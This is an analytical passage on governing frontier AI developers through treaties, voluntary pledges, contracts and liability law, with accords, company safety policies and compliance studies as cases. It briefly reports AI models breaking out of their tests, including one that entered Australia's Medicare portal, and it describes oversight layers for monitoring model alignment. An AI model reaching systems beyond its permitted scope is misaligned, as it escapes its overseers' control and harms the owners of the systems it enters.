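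An international obligation on a company can still be worth having when the body that imposes it depends on governments to enforce it. National courts also rely on police they don't command. European governments have a strong habit of obeying the Court of Justice because their trade, travel and farm payments depend on the same legal system. A new AI authority couldn't rely on such a habit, and its first serious order might go to the most valuable company in a powerful country.

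The United States and China have both resisted this kind of authority. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. China rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Neither is likely to let an independent commission put administrators into OpenAI or Alibaba, and a treaty without them would not cover most frontier developers.

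The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate and fine AI companies, even those headquartered outside the EU. A small group of other countries could start by giving a joint body similar powers over companies that want to sell in their markets. This would cover many of the products people use, but not a model used only inside a company in San Francisco or a military model in Beijing.

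A treaty can also set duties for companies and leave enforcement to national courts. The United States and China both accept this for airlines. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is liable if a passenger on an international flight dies or is injured in an accident. It must pay damages of up to about $200,000 per passenger even if it wasn't at fault. American courts apply these rules to airlines directly, without a separate statute, and no international authority supervises them.

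An AI treaty could use the same method to make developers pay for damage their agents do abroad. The method would work less well for limits on training, because nobody has an injury to sue over when a company starts a forbidden run, and a court may never hear about it. A duty to warn the affected country after a serious incident would be easier to start with, because it would be simple to write into a treaty and OpenAI has already told Australia's parliament that it would support mandatory reporting.

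## Pledges that companies sign themselves

A company can't become a party to a treaty, but it can sign a promise. A **pledge** is a public promise by a company about its own conduct, with no law or contract behind it. Four questions separate it from stronger commitments:

| | Who can complain? | Who decides if there was a breach? | What follows a breach? | Who can withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
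| Pledge | Anyone, but the company need not answer | In practice, the company | Bad publicity | The company, at any time |
| Contract | The other side | A court or arbitrator | Damages, or an order to perform | Either side, if the contract allows it |
| Regulation | The regulator, and sometimes victims | The regulator, then a court | Fines, orders or loss of a licence | Only the government, by repealing it |
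| Treaty duty | The other parties | The parties, or a court they have accepted | Reparation, or sanctions | The state, usually after notice |

A company's promise doesn't become a treaty when a government also signs it. In 1933 Iran signed an oil concession with the British company that later became BP. Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two countries, but in 1952 the International Court of Justice held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. Unlike that contract, the joint texts on AI don't give companies rights they can enforce.

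### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more, including Nvidia, joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release any model whose risks it could not keep below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

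This promise could stop a training run, but each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has crossed it. A company may also keep commercially sensitive information from the public, and it need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its risk assessments.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the other signers as executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

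The accord has four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
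4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers training, so it would apply to a model like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Mascellino notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases of models reaching systems outside their tests.

The accord does badly on the four tests, though. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of its layers limits how capable a model may be. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it.

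The government has since set deadlines. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the force expects companies to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December 2026. The internal controls and the board committees are due by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses either deadline.

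The deadlines are in an odd order, because the auditors are due a month before the controls they will audit. This could make sense if the auditors help design the controls, but then they would be checking their own work.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

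The accord also has defenders. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves some questions open. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start".

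### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

States and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The ten companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussion.

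The signers promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the meeting, said it had produced commitments from everyone on independent evaluation, incident alerts and developers' responsibility.

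Of the companies that signed, only Mistral, which is French, and Cohere, which is Canadian, have their headquarters in a country that also signed. If OpenAI broke its promise, none of the six governments that signed could regulate it as its home state. They could restrict what it sells in their markets, as they could before the pledge.

The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. King Charles III had invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that runs conferences, drafted the text. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signers. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. They also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment.

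Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, defended the principles by saying that developers should build AI as a tool and not as an autonomous entity that humans might "risk ceding control to". LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Even if they did, a judge would struggle to decide whether a company had been honest enough by design. Anyone could check a pledge that names an action and a deadline, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December.

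### Do companies keep their pledges?

The best evidence on an earlier pledge of this kind concerns the promises that 16 companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023 onwards. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, though some of them may have had good security that they didn't disclose.

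Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025, when Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the 12 frameworks published under them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best practice among its rivals on every point would still have scored only 52%.

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its pledge. However, the companies generally had not specified which AI abilities would lead them to pause development, a gap that bears directly on the Seoul text. Outsiders could therefore hardly tell when a company ought to stop.

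A complaint that a company has broken its pledge may achieve little. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first safety report on it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. Britain and South Korea, which hosted the summit, had no power to rule on the matter, and it went no further.

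Chemical companies have a longer record with such pledges. The American trade association that backed the Chemical Weapons Convention also ran Responsible Care, a voluntary programme on pollution and safety adopted after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were cutting pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside it. They attributed this to the lack of penalties, which let poor performers join for the reputation. The association later made outside certification compulsory for members.

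### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a set threshold of ability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that promise with public goals that the company describes as non-binding.

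Anthropic's reason was that its rivals had made no equivalent promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this argument, if only the careful company stops, others will build the same technology and the careful company will lose its influence. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

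According to Sofi, Anthropic's new policy also added promises of regular risk reports, outside review in high-risk cases, protection for whistleblowers and a safety roadmap on which the company will publicly grade itself. These promises make the company easier to monitor, but they would not stop a training run.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to keep selling would make it too. The Centre for the Governance of AI replied that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push for stronger regulation, and that its efforts seemed to fall short of this. Anthropic has since called for strong federal rules, but it also circulated its weak draft bill.

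Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model whose risks it could not control. The new policy may conflict with that promise, but no court or official is responsible for deciding whether it does.

### How a pledge becomes enforceable

Legislators can require companies to keep the commitments they publish. California's SB 53, for example, lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. A company can therefore be fined for secretly ignoring a promise to pause, but it can still openly delete the promise, as Anthropic did.

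The EU's 2025 code of practice is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show that they obey the AI Act, a law that companies can't rewrite. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, so refusing gained it much less than it would have if the code were a pledge with no law behind it.

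**Consumer protection law** can punish a company for false statements it makes voluntarily. US federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission used this ban against Facebook for breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook accepted an order in 2012. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held, in a case against Nike, that a company's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as advertising. Nike later settled for $1.5 million.

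These laws work best against precise claims. If a company says an outside auditor tested its model when none did, it has made a false statement of fact. If it says it puts safety first, American courts will usually treat this as "puffery", vague boasting that no sensible customer relies on. Companies therefore have a legal reason to make their pledges vaguer and to call them goals.

Investors may become a second group with a right to complain. Basu reports that a leaked prospectus shows Anthropic preparing to sell shares to the public. American securities law makes a company liable for important false statements in a prospectus, so describing its safety controls there would carry more legal risk than using the same words on its website.

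Governments can also write a pledge into their contracts to buy AI. A July 2025 order by Trump already requires federal contracts for language models to include his "unbiased AI principles", and makes the seller pay the cost of removing a model if the agency cancels over a breach. An agency could add the accord's four layers in the same way. Under the False Claims Act, a seller that lied about them to get paid could owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who exposed the lie could receive a share of the money. But governments don't always want stricter terms, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

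Companies can make their own promises enforceable by signing a contract with someone who has a reason to enforce it. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, over 200 clothing brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions. It provided for independent inspections, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration. They did so twice, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million towards repairs at its suppliers' factories. The White House accord also has inspectors, but it has no party like the unions to enforce it.

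### A step towards a treaty, or a substitute for one?

Voluntary texts have sometimes led to treaties. In 1985 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a code of conduct on pesticides for governments and manufacturers. In 1989 it added a voluntary procedure under which importing countries could refuse certain dangerous chemicals. Governments and companies learned to run the procedure, and in 1998 states made it compulsory in the Rotterdam Convention.

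Something similar could happen with AI. The White House accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and a treaty would need the auditors and internal records that the accord asks companies to put in place. Signing may also shift a company's position. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the main policy statements of five developers and finds that Meta's does not mention external audits. Zuckerberg has now promised to hire an auditor.

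Some companies say they want more than pledges. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic suggests a treaty with China, modelled on the American-Soviet missile talks of the 1970s, to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Meta's statement deals only with cooperation between the laboratories and the US government.

The history of private security companies is less encouraging. Guards from the American firm Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Baghdad in 2007. Three years later, 58 companies signed an international code of conduct that governments had helped to negotiate. An association was set up to monitor the code, and the US State Department made membership a condition of some of its largest contracts. These steps made the pledge easier to enforce, but UN talks on a binding convention, which also began after 2010, had not produced one by 2025. Governments that could already control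 their own contractors had little reason to accept a treaty.

In Washington, the accord so far looks more like a substitute for a federal law. Trump opposes such a law, and at the signing Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Voters who hear that six companies have accepted audits may also feel less urgency about passing one.

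The Paris Call is more plausibly a step toward a treaty, because its signers include governments that could negotiate one, but neither the United States nor China signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic can promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but they can't guarantee that the US government will admit foreign inspectors or that a later president won't order them to keep an incident secret.
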